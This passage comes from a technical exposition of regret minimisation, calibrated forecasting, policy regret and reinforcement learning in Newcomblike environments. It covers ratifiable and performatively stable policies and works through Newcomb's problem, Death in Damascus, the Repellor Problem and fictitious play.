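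Hart and Mas-Colell prove that if every player uses this procedure, the frequencies of play converge with probability 1 to the set of correlated equilibria. By the algebra above, every player's internal regret vanishes, and any act whose share of a player's rounds doesn't shrink to zero gets ever closer to being ratifiable relative to those frequencies.

The frequencies are guaranteed to approach the set, but they may keep moving around near it without approaching any single point. They can't stay inside the set unless the players settle on a pure Nash equilibrium. If the frequencies were in the set from some round onwards, all regrets would be zero, so no player would switch again and the same combination of acts would repeat forever.

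The chance of repeating the last act is also essential. Suppose two people want to choose the same side of the road but start on different sides. If both always switched when the other side looked better, they would swap sides forever and never match. No correlated equilibrium consists only of mismatches, so their play would never approach one. With some chance of repeating, one of them eventually stays put while the other switches, and they match.

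Regret matching protects a player only if the others behave in a suitably simple way. An opponent who knows that she is using it could keep her regret from vanishing. Hart and Mas-Colell describe a second procedure that works whatever the opponents do. The player chooses probabilities *q* for her acts so that the flow of probability into each act balances the flow out of it:

Σ *q*(b) × D⁺(b, a) = *q*(a) × Σ D⁺(a, b)

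where both sums run over b, and D⁺ is D with negative values replaced by 0. In the Chicken example, this requires *q*(swerve) × 0.1 = *q*(drive on) × 0.6, so she swerves with probability 6/7.

To see why this works, we can treat her positive regrets as the coordinates of a point. If we multiply each regret by the amount the next round is expected to add to it, the balance condition makes the products sum to zero, whatever the opponent does. So on average the next round doesn't push the point further in the direction it has already gone. Total regret then grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, and average regret shrinks towards zero.

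### Calibrated forecasts

Players can also reach correlated equilibria by predicting each other, without calculating regret. A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) shows that if each player makes calibrated forecasts of what the other will do and plays a best response to each forecast, breaking ties by a fixed rule, the frequencies of play converge to the set of correlated equilibria.

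The central step resembles the proof of the ratifiability lemma. In the rounds where a player chose act a, her forecasts may have differed, but a was a best response to each of them, so it is also a best response to their average. Because the forecasts are calibrated, this average matches what the other player did in those rounds. Act a is therefore ratifiable relative to the observed frequencies.

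Players who best respond to calibrated forecasts may not reach a correlated equilibrium if their best responses are tied. In matching pennies, one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they don't. Suppose each player always forecasts a 50% chance that the other will play heads. Heads and tails are then equally good, and both players break the tie by playing tails in odd rounds and heads in even ones. Their forecasts are calibrated, but the coins match every time. The losing player would do better to reverse every choice, so this isn't a correlated equilibrium.

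No deterministic forecasting method is calibrated for every possible sequence of events. But Foster and Vohra show that a player who randomises her forecasts can be calibrated whatever her opponent does. Calibration doesn't narrow down which equilibrium the players reach, since in almost every game each correlated equilibrium is the limit of some calibrated forecasting rules. These results don't cover many other natural learning rules, some of which never converge.

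### When the environment responds

External and internal regret hold the states fixed while changing the learner's acts. This makes sense when her acts don't affect the states, as with the weather, but less sense when later states depend on what she did earlier. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that the comparison then describes an odd situation, in which the environment responds to the learner's actual acts while she secretly does something else. They propose *policy regret*, which compares the learner's total reward with what she would have received had she used an alternative policy from the start and the environment had responded to it. In their main results, the alternatives are the policies of always doing the same act.

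In a repeated version of Newcomb's problem, the host puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box each day if the player took only that box the day before, and leaves it empty if the player took both. The transparent box always holds $1,000. The figures below are daily averages, excluding the first day.

| Steady choice | Reward | External regret | Internal regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $999,000 |
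| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

A player who always takes both boxes finds the opaque box empty every day. With the contents held fixed, taking only the opaque box would have earned nothing, so the player has no external or internal regret. But always taking one box would have earned $999,000 more a day, because the opaque box would have been full. As in the earlier example of 100 rounds with a perfect predictor, a player who always takes one box has external and internal regret, but would have earned less by always taking both.

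No player can have both low external regret and low policy regret here. If a player takes one box in a fraction *f* of the rounds, the external regret is 1,000 × *f* and the policy regret is 999,000 × (1 − *f*). Any learner whose external regret vanishes must therefore eventually take both boxes in almost every round. A player who uses regret matching and starts with one box will eventually switch to both, because D(one box, both boxes) is positive, and will never switch back.

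The claim that a learner has "no regret" is therefore incomplete unless we know which alternative the learner is compared with and whether the environment may respond to that alternative. A player can have no regret and still earn a thousandth of what another steady policy would have earned. Vanishing internal regret leads to ratifiable acts, and taking both boxes is the only ratifiable act in each round, but neither fact implies that the learner earns much. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) makes a related objection to regret as a standard of rationality. In its version of Newcomb's problem, minimising regret means choosing the policy with the lowest actual reward, because this keeps the value of the acts not taken low.

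Two-boxers are right that, on any given day, the contents are settled and taking both boxes adds $1,000. But today's choice also causes tomorrow's box to be full or empty, so a causal decision theorist who plans ahead will take one box every day except the last. The learner's low reward therefore comes from scoring each round separately, which ignores the effect of a choice on later rounds, and not from causal decision theory. If the host instead filled the box by predicting each day's choice, one-boxers and two-boxers would disagree about whether policy regret is the right measure, just as they disagree about the original problem.

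### Which learners can keep policy regret low

Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee vanishing policy regret against every environment that responds to the learner's choices. Suppose the host fills the box in every later round if the player's first choice is the right one and never fills it otherwise, and the player doesn't know which choice is right. However the player randomizes the first choice, some host of this kind has a fixed chance of leaving the box empty in all later rounds, whatever the player does then.

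Low policy regret is possible if the environment's rewards depend on only a limited number of recent acts. The learner divides the rounds into batches, repeats one act throughout each batch, and gives an ordinary low-regret algorithm only the batch's average reward. The previous batch affects rewards in just the first few rounds of the next. In the repeated Newcomb problem, with batches of 100 days, the averages are as follows.

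| Choice in this batch | One box in the last batch | Both boxes in the last batch |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | $11,000 | $1,000 |

Taking one box is now better by $989,000 whatever the player did before, so the ordinary algorithm learns to do it. The averages after a switch, $990,000 and $11,000, equal the evidential expected values of the two acts with a 99% accurate predictor, because the contents match the player's current choice on 99 days out of 100. In a standard setting with finitely many acts, where the learner sees only the reward of the act she did, the method's total regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3), faster than the square root of T that is possible for external regret.

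Whether the two measures conflict depends on how the environment responds to the player. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) constructs an environment where, as in the repeated Newcomb problem, low external regret requires high policy regret, and low policy regret requires high external regret. But the paper also shows that the conflict disappears when both players use low-external-regret algorithms that are *stable*, meaning that a change in the opponent's last few moves has only a small effect on what the algorithm does next. Each player's policy regret, measured against fixed acts, then vanishes too. The host in the Newcomb problem isn't stable, since changing one of the player's choices completely changes what the host does the next day.

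Comparing the learner only with fixed acts can still miss better options. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which two players with vanishing external regret end up defecting almost all the time, and each gets a payoff of 0.2 per round. Two players who cooperate at first and then copy each other's last move get 0.6 each, but their external regret never vanishes, because defecting would always have given a higher payoff with the other's moves held fixed.

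Liu and colleagues therefore compare the learner with strategies that respond to the history of play, and let the opponents respond as well. By this measure, the two players who copy each other have vanishing regret. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) likewise compares the learner with the best fixed policy, taking into account the response that policy would have produced. A policy here can depend on what the learner has observed. Both approaches limit the role of memory, and Liu and colleagues prove that without such limits the regret can stay high however long the game lasts.

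## What reinforcement learning can settle on when the environment responds to the policy

A company wants its self-driving cars to arrive quickly and avoid collisions. It could run a trial in which each car randomly picks careful or aggressive driving every morning. Other drivers don't know which style the car has picked, so they treat it the same in both cases. Careful driving will probably do better, because the reduction in accidents matters more than the extra travel time.

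*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes how other drivers can respond if the company makes all its cars careful all the time. Once these drivers find out, they cut in front of the cars and deny them right of way. Journeys then take much longer than in the trial, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

There is some evidence that people do this. *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020) found that participants in China and South Korea intended to bully automated vehicles more than they intended to bully human drivers. The questionnaire measured only intentions, but InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* describes a driver who goes first at stop signs even when a Waymo robotaxi has right of way, because she knows it will stop. Waymo has since made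 its cars "confidently assertive", according to *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). The company said it did this because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

Bell and colleagues ask what happens when an agent has to find its policy by trial and error, rather than people deciding to change it, as they did at Waymo.

### Environments that respond to a policy

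In *reinforcement learning*, an agent repeatedly observes its situation, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new situation. It aims for a high total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Researchers call the situations "states", but unlike the states in a decision table, they can depend on what the agent does.

In the standard model, the *Markov decision process*, the reward and the chance of reaching each new situation depend only on the current situation and the action. In a *Newcomblike decision process*, they may also depend directly on the agent's policy. For example, what happens after a car brakes at a junction may also depend on how often cars of that type brake there.

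Games are a special case of environments that respond to the policy, but a Newcomblike environment doesn't have to respond rationally. Bell and colleagues think this fits driving, since most people probably don't reason well about rare disasters such as crashes, and they have only a simplified idea of how a self-driving car behaves. Recommendation systems are another example. Someone may want to watch a cat video but skip it because they know that if they watched it, the system would recommend little else.

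The model also defines a reward for actions that the policy never takes, so we can ask what an agent whose policy is always to take one box would earn by taking both. Jeffrey had to imagine cases involving strokes and truth drugs to separate deciding on an act from performing it. Here the policy corresponds to the decision, and the action drawn from it corresponds to the performance.

### How the agent learns

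Bell and colleagues study agents that learn the values of actions. The true value of an action, given a policy, is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards, in an environment that responds to that policy. When there is only one situation and only the immediate reward counts, this value is U(action given policy), the quantity in the ratifiability test. The agent doesn't know the true values, so it keeps an estimate, called a *Q-value*, for each action in each situation.

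After each reward, the agent moves the chosen action's Q-value part of the way towards that reward. If the Q-value is 5, the reward is 15 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new Q-value is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. When more situations follow, *Q-learning* first adds the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next situation to the reward.

The agent then needs a way to turn Q-values into a policy. It can't just take the action with the highest Q-value every time, because it might never discover that another action is better. Two common solutions are:

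- *Epsilon-greedy* choice. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise tries one of the others at random.
- *Softmax* choice. The agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q ÷ β), where β is a positive number called the temperature. With two actions whose Q-values are 5 and 10, the worse one has a probability of about 27% at a temperature of 5, and less than 1% at a temperature of 1.

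Designers usually lower ε or the temperature over time, so that the agent explores at first and later relies on what it has learned.

### Newcomb's problem for a learner

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not which action the agent will draw from it. The transparent box holds 5. If the policy is to take one box with probability *p*, the opaque box holds 10 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. So

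value of one box = 10*p*

value of both boxes = 5 + 10*p*

value of the policy = *p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (5 + 10*p*) = 5 + 5*p*

| Probability of one box | One box | Both boxes | The policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 8.75 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The agent earns 5 more by taking both boxes than by taking one, whatever its policy. An agent that shifts gradually towards the better action therefore takes both boxes more and more often, and each shift lowers the value of both actions. It moves towards *p* = 0, where it earns 5, although it would earn 10 at *p* = 1.

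Once the softmax agent's Q-values are accurate, they differ by 5, so the temperature alone determines its policy. Lowering the temperature makes the agent take the action with the higher Q-value more often, but this reduces its average reward. At a temperature of 20, it takes one box about 44% of the time and earns an average of 7.2 a round. At 5 it earns 6.3, and at 1 it earns 5.03.

The car problem has roughly the same structure. Careful driving corresponds to taking both boxes, since it is better on any given day whatever other drivers expect. A reputation for not giving way corresponds to the 10 in the opaque box, and the cars lose that reputation by driving carefully. In its trial, the company measured the difference between the two actions under a half-half policy, which corresponds to the second and third columns of the table, but it needed the last column.

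How much the agent loses depends on how accurately the predictor tracks its policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the opaque one. If the agent takes one box with probability *p*, the predictor predicts one box with probability *p* × (2α − 1) + (1 − α), where α is its accuracy, between 0.5 and 1. At an accuracy of 0.9, always taking one box earns $9 on average and always taking both earns $2. At 0.5, where the prediction is random, the figures are $5 and $6. The two policies earn the same at 0.55. But under any given policy, taking both boxes pays $1 more than taking one, so a learner that compares actions finds the same advantage at every accuracy. Acting on that advantage lowers its average earnings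 when the accuracy is above 0.55.

All this depends on the predictor responding to the policy. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy. The average reward then depends only on the action, and the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. A learner's average reward from each action approaches that action's evidential expected value, so it learns to take one box if the predictor is accurate. Oesterheld (2018) makes this point in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for computer programs, because a program can at least act pseudo-randomly, and someone with its source code could know the probabilities it uses.

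### Death in Damascus for a learner

In the learning version of Death in Damascus, Death also knows the policy but not the action. If the man stays in Damascus with probability *d*, Death goes there with probability *d*. Surviving is worth 10, so

value of Damascus = 10 × (1 − *d*)

value of Aleppo = 10*d*

value of the policy = 20 × *d* × (1 − *d*)

As with Halpern's red and blue boxes, only the half-half policy is ratifiable. It is also the only optimal policy, since 20 × *d* × (1 − *d*) is largest at *d* = 1/2.

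Ordinary Markov decision processes always have an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. More importantly, any policy whose actions are all best given that policy, in every situation, is optimal. This follows from the *Bellman equation*, which says that the value of a situation under an optimal policy is the value of the best action available there. A learner can therefore improve its policy by looking for better actions until it finds none. The equation fails in Newcomb's problem. Under the optimal policy the agent earns 10, but the best action given that policy is to take both boxes, which is worth 15.

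Another difference is that the best policy can depend on where the agent starts. Suppose drivers on the motorway judge a car by how cars of its type behave in town. The best way to drive in town then depends partly on how often the car's journeys begin on the motorway.

### Only ratifiable policies can last

Bell and colleagues call a policy *strongly ratifiable* if, in each situation under consideration, every action it takes with positive probability has the highest value of any available action, given that the agent follows that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes is the only strongly ratifiable policy.

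Their main theorem concerns agents that meet two conditions:

- The agent is *greedy in the limit*. For any fixed margin, however small, the probability that it takes an action whose Q-value is below the highest by at least that margin goes to zero.
- Its Q-values are *accurate in the limit*. If its policy converges, its Q-values converge to the true values given the policy it converges to.

If such an agent's policy converges, the policy it converges to is strongly ratifiable in every situation the agent visits infinitely often.

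If the theorem were false, then in some situation the agent keeps returning to, its limiting policy would take an action A with probability, say, 20%, even though another action B was worth 1 more given that policy. Because the Q-values become accurate, B's would eventually exceed A's by more than one-half. Because the agent becomes greedy, its probability of taking A would then go to zero rather than 20%, so the policy couldn't have been the limit.

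The result needs both conditions. An epsilon-greedy agent that never lowers ε from 0.1 isn't greedy in the limit. In Newcomb's problem it can settle on taking one box 10% of the time. This policy isn't ratifiable, and it earns 5.5, slightly more than the ratifiable policy. An agent with inaccurate Q-values may stay with an inferior action because it wrongly rates the alternatives lower. The restriction to situations visited infinitely often is needed because an agent that always avoids a junction never gets to correct what it plans to do there.

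Bell and colleagues prove that Q-learning and two similar methods, SARSA and Expected SARSA, satisfy the accuracy condition if the agent keeps a separate Q-value for every action in every situation, tries each action infinitely often and uses suitable learning rates. The proof also requires a *continuous* environment, in which a small change in the policy has only a small effect on the rewards and on the chances of reaching each situation. In such an environment, recent rewards become a good guide to the policy's true values as the policy settles down. The theorem also applies to agents that approximate the Q-values with a neural network, if the approximation converges to the true values.

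An agent can explore infinitely often and still become greedy. If it explores with probability ε = 1/*t* in round *t*, the expected number of exploratory actions is about 10 in the first 10,000 rounds and 14 in the first million, and it grows without limit. If ε is 1/*t*² instead, the expected total over all rounds is less than two.

The theorem assumes that the policy converges, but it may not. In Death in Damascus, the theorem rules out convergence to any policy except choosing each city with probability one half. An epsilon-greedy agent whose ε goes to zero can't converge to that policy because it always strongly favours one city, so its policy never converges.

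### Why the environment has to be continuous

Every continuous Newcomblike decision process has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. The proof uses Kakutani's theorem, as Halpern's did for single choices. Continuity also guarantees that an optimal policy exists, because a policy's value varies continuously over a closed and bounded set of policies.

If the environment is discontinuous, neither an optimal policy nor a ratifiable one is guaranteed to exist. In Halpern's example, the predictor puts the money in the red box if the agent randomises at all, and neither kind of policy exists. In the wine example from Cooper and colleagues, the predictor poisons the bottle if there is any chance that the agent will drink, and an optimal policy exists but no ratifiable one does.

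Bell and colleagues expect many real environments to be continuous because an observer rarely knows a policy's exact probabilities. Even an observer with the source code may have to estimate the probabilities by running the program many times, and these estimates change gradually as the probabilities change.

This would be enough to restore a ratifiable policy in the wine example. Suppose the predictor runs the agent's policy 100 times and poisons the wine if the agent drinks in any of the runs. If the agent drinks about once in 10,000 times, there is a 99% chance that the wine is not poisoned. Good wine is worth 1 and poisoned wine −100, so drinking is worth about 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or roughly 0, the same as abstaining. The policy is ratifiable at the exact drinking probability that makes the two options equal in value.

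### What limited exploration allows

An agent that stops exploring may never find out what some actions are worth, so Bell and colleagues define a second notion. A policy is *weakly ratifiable* if all the actions it takes in a given situation are equally good, given that policy, even if actions it never takes are much better. Every policy that always takes the same action in the same situation is therefore weakly ratifiable, including the policy of always taking one box.

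A matching theorem covers agents whose Q-values become accurate only for the actions they take infinitely often. If the other conditions hold, such an agent's policy can converge only to a weakly ratifiable one. The argument about A and B still works when the agent keeps taking both, but not when it has stopped taking B.

This weaker requirement can help the agent. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem never explores, so it always takes the action with the higher Q-value. Its learning rate is 0.1, and both Q-values start at 20. The predictor is always right, so the agent earns 10 a round when it takes one box and 5 when it takes both. Both Q-values fall, and the agent switches actions whenever the Q-value of its current action drops below the other. After the agent has taken both boxes 11 times, the Q-value of doing so is 9.7. The Q-value of taking one box never falls below 10, so the agent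 takes one box from then on and earns the maximum.

The agent keeps to the best policy only because it underestimates what taking both boxes would pay. Its Q-value for both boxes is 9.7, but given its policy they would pay 15. If it took both boxes once by accident, that Q-value would rise to about 10.2, and the agent would abandon the best policy. More exploration would give it better information about its actions and make that policy impossible to keep.

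Even the weak test can exclude the best policy. In another example by Bell and colleagues, the agent does its first action with probability *p*, and the rewards are

first action: 1 − 100 × (*p* − 1/2)²

second action: −100 × (*p* − 1/2)²

The environment penalises any departure from an even mixture, whichever action the agent takes, and the first action also earns a bonus of 1. A policy that takes the first action with probability *p* has value *p* − 100 × (*p* − 1/2)², which is highest at *p* = 0.505, where it is 0.5025. Given that policy, the first action is worth 0.9975 and the second −0.0025. The policy sometimes takes the second action even though the first is better, so it isn't even weakly ratifiable.

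Because the first action is always worth 1 more than the second, no mixed policy is ratifiable, which leaves only the two pure policies. Always doing the second action earns −25, and always doing the first, the only strongly ratifiable policy, earns −24. If a learner settles on a policy, it must be one of these two, although nearly any roughly even mixture would earn far more.

### Three ratifiable policies in one game

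An environment may have several ratifiable policies, and the theorem does not determine which one a learner will reach. In Bell and colleagues' Coordination Game, the agent and an opponent each choose *a* or *b*. Each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and 0 if they differ. The two draw their actions independently, using the same policy. If that policy assigns probability *p* to *a*, the expected payoff is 2*p* for *a* and 1 − *p* for *b*.

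| Ratifiable policy | Value of *a* | Value of *b* | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always *a* | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Always *b* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *a* with probability 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The values are the same as with the Nice Demon, and a learner can go wrong in the same way. If it chooses *a* less than a third of the time, it finds that *b* gives a higher reward and moves away from the policy with value 2. The mixed policy is worse still. A policy that chooses *a* with probability *p* has value 2*p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is lowest at *p* = 1/3, the mixed policy. So the worst policy in this game has the same property that picks out the best policy in Death in Damascus.

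Both results have counterparts in game theory. When the opponent in a symmetric game follows the agent's own policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use it, and a game can have good and bad equilibria. When the opponent in a zero-sum game sees the agent's policy and plays a best response, only a *maximin* policy, one with the best guaranteed result, can be ratifiable. In rock-paper-scissors against such an opponent, some learners of this kind find the optimal policy, which is to play each move a third of the time.

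### Retraining instead of learning action by action

The gap between ratifiable and optimal policies also arises without Q-values. A company might release a policy, collect data on how people respond to it, compute the best policy for those data and then release that one. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies this kind of repeated retraining. It calls a policy *performatively stable* if the policy is optimal in the environment it brings about, with that environment held fixed. A policy that is strongly ratifiable in every situation is performatively stable.

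Retraining provably converges to a stable policy in a modified version of the problem, provided that the environment isn't too sensitive to the policy. This version subtracts a penalty from the reward, which keeps successive policies from changing too abruptly.

Their example of a stable policy that isn't optimal has one situation and two actions. The agent takes the first action with probability *q*. The reward is 0.5 − 0.2*q* for the first action and 0.5 + 0.2*q* for the second. The second action is better whenever *q* is above zero, so the only stable policy is always to take it, which gives a reward of 0.5. But taking the first action a quarter of the time raises the reward for the second to 0.55, and the average reward to 0.525. To keep the second action's reward above 0.5, the agent has to keep sometimes taking the first, even though its reward is lower. Later work on retraining also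 aimed at stable policies, until *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gave a method that converges to the optimal one under certain conditions.

### What this means for the maxim of ratifiability

Bell and colleagues' theorems describe which policies a certain kind of learning procedure can converge to. They don't take a position on whether rational choices must be ratifiable. The learner gives up an unratifiable policy because it compares actions with its own policy held fixed, and it would do this whether or not that is a good way to choose. The theorems therefore don't support the maxim of ratifiability.

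Q-learning avoids one doubt about Skyrms's model, which is Spohn and Levi's objection to giving a deliberating agent probabilities for her own acts. A Q-learner has no beliefs about its own choices. The probabilities in its policy describe how it behaves, and the environment responds to them. Its resting points therefore have to be ratifiable even if Spohn and Levi are right about deliberation.

As in the repeated Newcomb problem, the learner's low reward is not an argument against causal decision theory. Whoever sets a policy before the predictor examines it causally influences what the box will contain, just as the car company influences other drivers' habits. Causal and evidential decision theorists would therefore both choose the policy of taking one box. They disagree only about what an agent should do once the predictor has examined its policy.

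The maxim would also allow the company to choose the best policy. If its options are whole policies, and each would bring about its own response, then supposing that it chooses one policy doesn't change what another would earn, so the best policy is ratifiable. The learner settles on a different policy because it applies the same test to single actions, and treats the response as fixed even though its actions together produce it.

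## When learning reaches a ratifiable policy and when it does not

The learners that Bell and colleagues study don't always reach a ratifiable policy, even when one exists. In Death in Damascus, an epsilon-greedy agent keeps changing its preferred city instead of settling on the policy of choosing each city with probability one half.

If ε is 0.01, the agent has only two policies: it can stay in Damascus with probability 0.99 or 0.01. While it mostly stays, Damascus is worth 0.1 and Aleppo 9.9, so experience eventually gives Aleppo the higher Q-value. The agent then switches, and the same thing happens in reverse. Lowering ε only moves the two policies further apart.

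Death responds to the policy the agent uses that day, not to the long-run average. So although the agent spends about half its time in each city in the long run, as it would under the ratifiable policy, it earns only 20 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.2 a day. Tossing a coin every day would earn 5 a day.

### Cooling slowly enough

A softmax agent can randomise evenly, because it gives equal probabilities to actions with equal Q-values. Bell and colleagues tested whether such an agent finds the right mixture in Asymmetric Death in Damascus, where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability *a*, then

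value of Aleppo = 10 − 5*a*

value of Damascus = 10*a*

These are equal at *a* = 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy and also the optimal one, worth about 6.67. The asymmetry makes success easier to recognise. In the original problem, an even mixture would be weak evidence of success, because a softmax agent at a high temperature randomises almost evenly whatever it has learned.

In the experiment, the temperature in round *n* was *n* to the power −α, so a larger α meant faster cooling. A run counted as a success if Aleppo's Q-value was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. That threshold lies between Aleppo's value under the ratifiable policy, 6.67, and its value under the policy of always going to Aleppo, 5. Bell and colleagues did 20,000 runs for each value of α, and 510,000 for each of the more finely spaced values between 0.5 and 0.55. The agent reliably found the ratifiable policy if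 the temperature fell slowly enough. The curve of success rates has a kink at α = 0.5, which kept appearing when they repeated the experiment and which they don't explain.

Fast cooling can end exploration too early. The temperature reaches 0.1 after about 2,150 rounds if α is 0.3, but after only 100 rounds if α is 0.5. Suppose that by then a few early deaths have lowered Damascus's Q-value to 3, while Aleppo's is 5. The agent now goes to Damascus only about twice in a billion rounds, so it keeps earning 5 in Aleppo and doesn't find out that Damascus would be worth 10.

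### A ratifiable policy that repels learners

Slow cooling doesn't help in the *Repellor Problem*, which Bell and colleagues designed to keep learners from settling. It has three actions, arranged in a cycle so that action 1 follows action 3. If the policy gives all three actions a probability of at least one-quarter, the expected reward for action *i* is

*p*(*i* + 1) + 8,788 × *p*(*i*) × (*p*(1) − 1/4) × (*p*(2) − 1/4) × (*p*(3) − 1/4)

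where *p* is the probability that the policy gives to an action. If any probability is below one-quarter, only the first term remains.

The only ratifiable policy is to take each action a third of the time. It is also the best policy, worth about 2.03, while any policy that gives some action less than one-quarter is worth at most 1/3. But suppose that the agent leans slightly towards action 1:

| Action | Probability | Expected reward |
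|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2.01 |

The action the agent already favours now has the highest reward, so the agent chooses it even more often. Once another action's probability drops below one-quarter, the large second term disappears and each action's reward is just the probability of the next action in the cycle. An agent that mostly takes action 1 then does better with action 3, one that mostly takes 3 does better with 2, and one that mostly takes 2 does better with 1.

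Bell and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the policy does not converge in the Repellor Problem. The theorem covers agents that explore forever, use the same learning rate for all three actions, and respond ever more strongly to small differences between Q-values, as a softmax agent does when its temperature goes to zero. By the earlier theorem about limits, such an agent could converge only to the even policy, which would require the differences between its Q-values to vanish. But near the even policy, updates widen those differences on average, and random rewards keep the Q-values from ever being exactly tied. Skyrms's deliberating agent has a similar unstable point with the Nice Demon, but she can move from there to certainty of one act. An agent in the Repellor Problem can't settle on one act in this way, because no pure policy is ratifiable.

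### Rock-paper-scissors with heavy losses

A much simpler game may have the same effect. In *loss-averse rock-paper-scissors*, the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the agent does. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Playing each move a third of the time is again the only ratifiable policy. An agent that mostly plays rock finds that paper does better, one that mostly plays paper finds that scissors does better, and so on.

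Bell and colleagues conjecture that a slowly cooling softmax agent never converges in this game. Five simulated runs fit the conjecture but do not prove it. They also believe that an epsilon-greedy agent's long-run share of each move never settles. In five runs with ε at 0.01, the agent kept changing its favourite move but took longer and longer to do so. Both conjectures still appear to be open.

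The agent would do better here if it failed to converge. Because both players use the same probabilities, wins and losses are equally common, and a round that isn't a draw averages −4.5. The ratifiable policy produces the fewest draws, so it is the worst policy in the game, averaging −3 a round. An epsilon-greedy agent that plays rock 99% of the time nearly always draws and averages about −0.09. In Death in Damascus, by contrast, the agent that never settled lost almost everything it could have earned.

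### How often each action is taken

Even if a policy keeps changing, the share of rounds in which the agent takes each action may approach a limit. Bell and colleagues prove three results about these limits for agents that explore less and less in problems with one situation. An action is *regular* if its share doesn't shrink to zero.

- All regular actions must be equally good, when we value each one under the policy of always taking it.
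- If there are several regular actions, then for each of them some other action must be at least as good while the agent is almost always taking the first. Otherwise the agent would eventually stay with that action for good.
- Suppose that the agent tries some action infinitely often but its share still shrinks to zero, and that nearly all the trials happen while the agent is mainly taking a regular action. Then either the action looks no better than a regular one in some of those trials, or it would be worse than the regular ones if the agent always took it.

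In Asymmetric Death in Damascus, an epsilon-greedy agent whose Q-values are averages of past rewards can't converge to the ratifiable policy, which goes to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. If its action frequencies converge, the frequency of Aleppo must approach 100%. Always going to Aleppo earns 5 and always staying in Damascus earns 0, so by the first result the two actions can't both be regular. By the third result, Damascus can't be the only regular action, because Aleppo earns more than 0 both for an agent that tries it while mainly staying in Damascus (10) and for one that always goes there (5).

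This happens because the agent can't stay in Damascus for long. Its occasional visits earn 10 each and slowly raise Damascus's Q-value above Aleppo's, which is about 5. The agent then makes Damascus its first choice, Death follows, and a few rewards of 0 bring the Q-value back down. Damascus's Q-value stays near 5, so the agent gets about as many rewards of 0 there as rewards of 10, and both become rarer as exploration fades. The agent eventually earns about 5 a round instead of 6.67.

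### Fictitious play

Game theorists had already studied this kind of cycling in *fictitious play*, a learning rule from 1951. *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers* (2026) defines it as a rule by which each player best responds to the frequencies of the opponents' past actions. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the opponent has played rock six times, paper three times and scissors once, the player chooses paper. If the frequencies converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium, much as a Q-learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy.

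In 1964, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley showed that the frequencies of play under fictitious play may not converge. In his game, each of two players has three actions, arranged in a cycle. The first player gets 1 for matching the second, the second gets 1 for being one step ahead of the first, and all other payoffs are 0. The only equilibrium is for both to choose each action a third of the time. Under fictitious play, the second player moves a step ahead, the first eventually follows, and the second moves ahead again. Each switch takes enough new rounds to outweigh a longer history than the last, so the players stay in each position for longer and longer and the frequencies keep swinging. As in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the cycle gives higher payoffs than the equilibrium, since one player or the other gets 1 in nearly every round instead of in two-thirds of rounds.

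Bell and colleagues list two classes of games in which fictitious play always converges. Julia Robinson proved this in 1951 for two-player zero-sum games, which include ordinary rock-paper-scissors but not the loss-averse version. Koichi Miyasawa proved it in 1961 for games with two players and two actions each, apart from some special cases. Both results show only that the frequencies of the players' actions converge. Players can have the right frequencies and still be predictable from one round to the next, as with the epsilon-greedy agent in Damascus.

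### Retraining a model on data it has influenced

A bank that considers a loan applicant high-risk may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence their own outcomes in this way. The bank repeatedly retrains its model on the resulting data.

Let L(N given M) be the expected loss, or prediction error, of model N on the data that result from using model M. Models can be *performatively stable* in the same sense as policies. A model M is stable if, for every alternative N,

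L(M given M) ≤ L(N given M)

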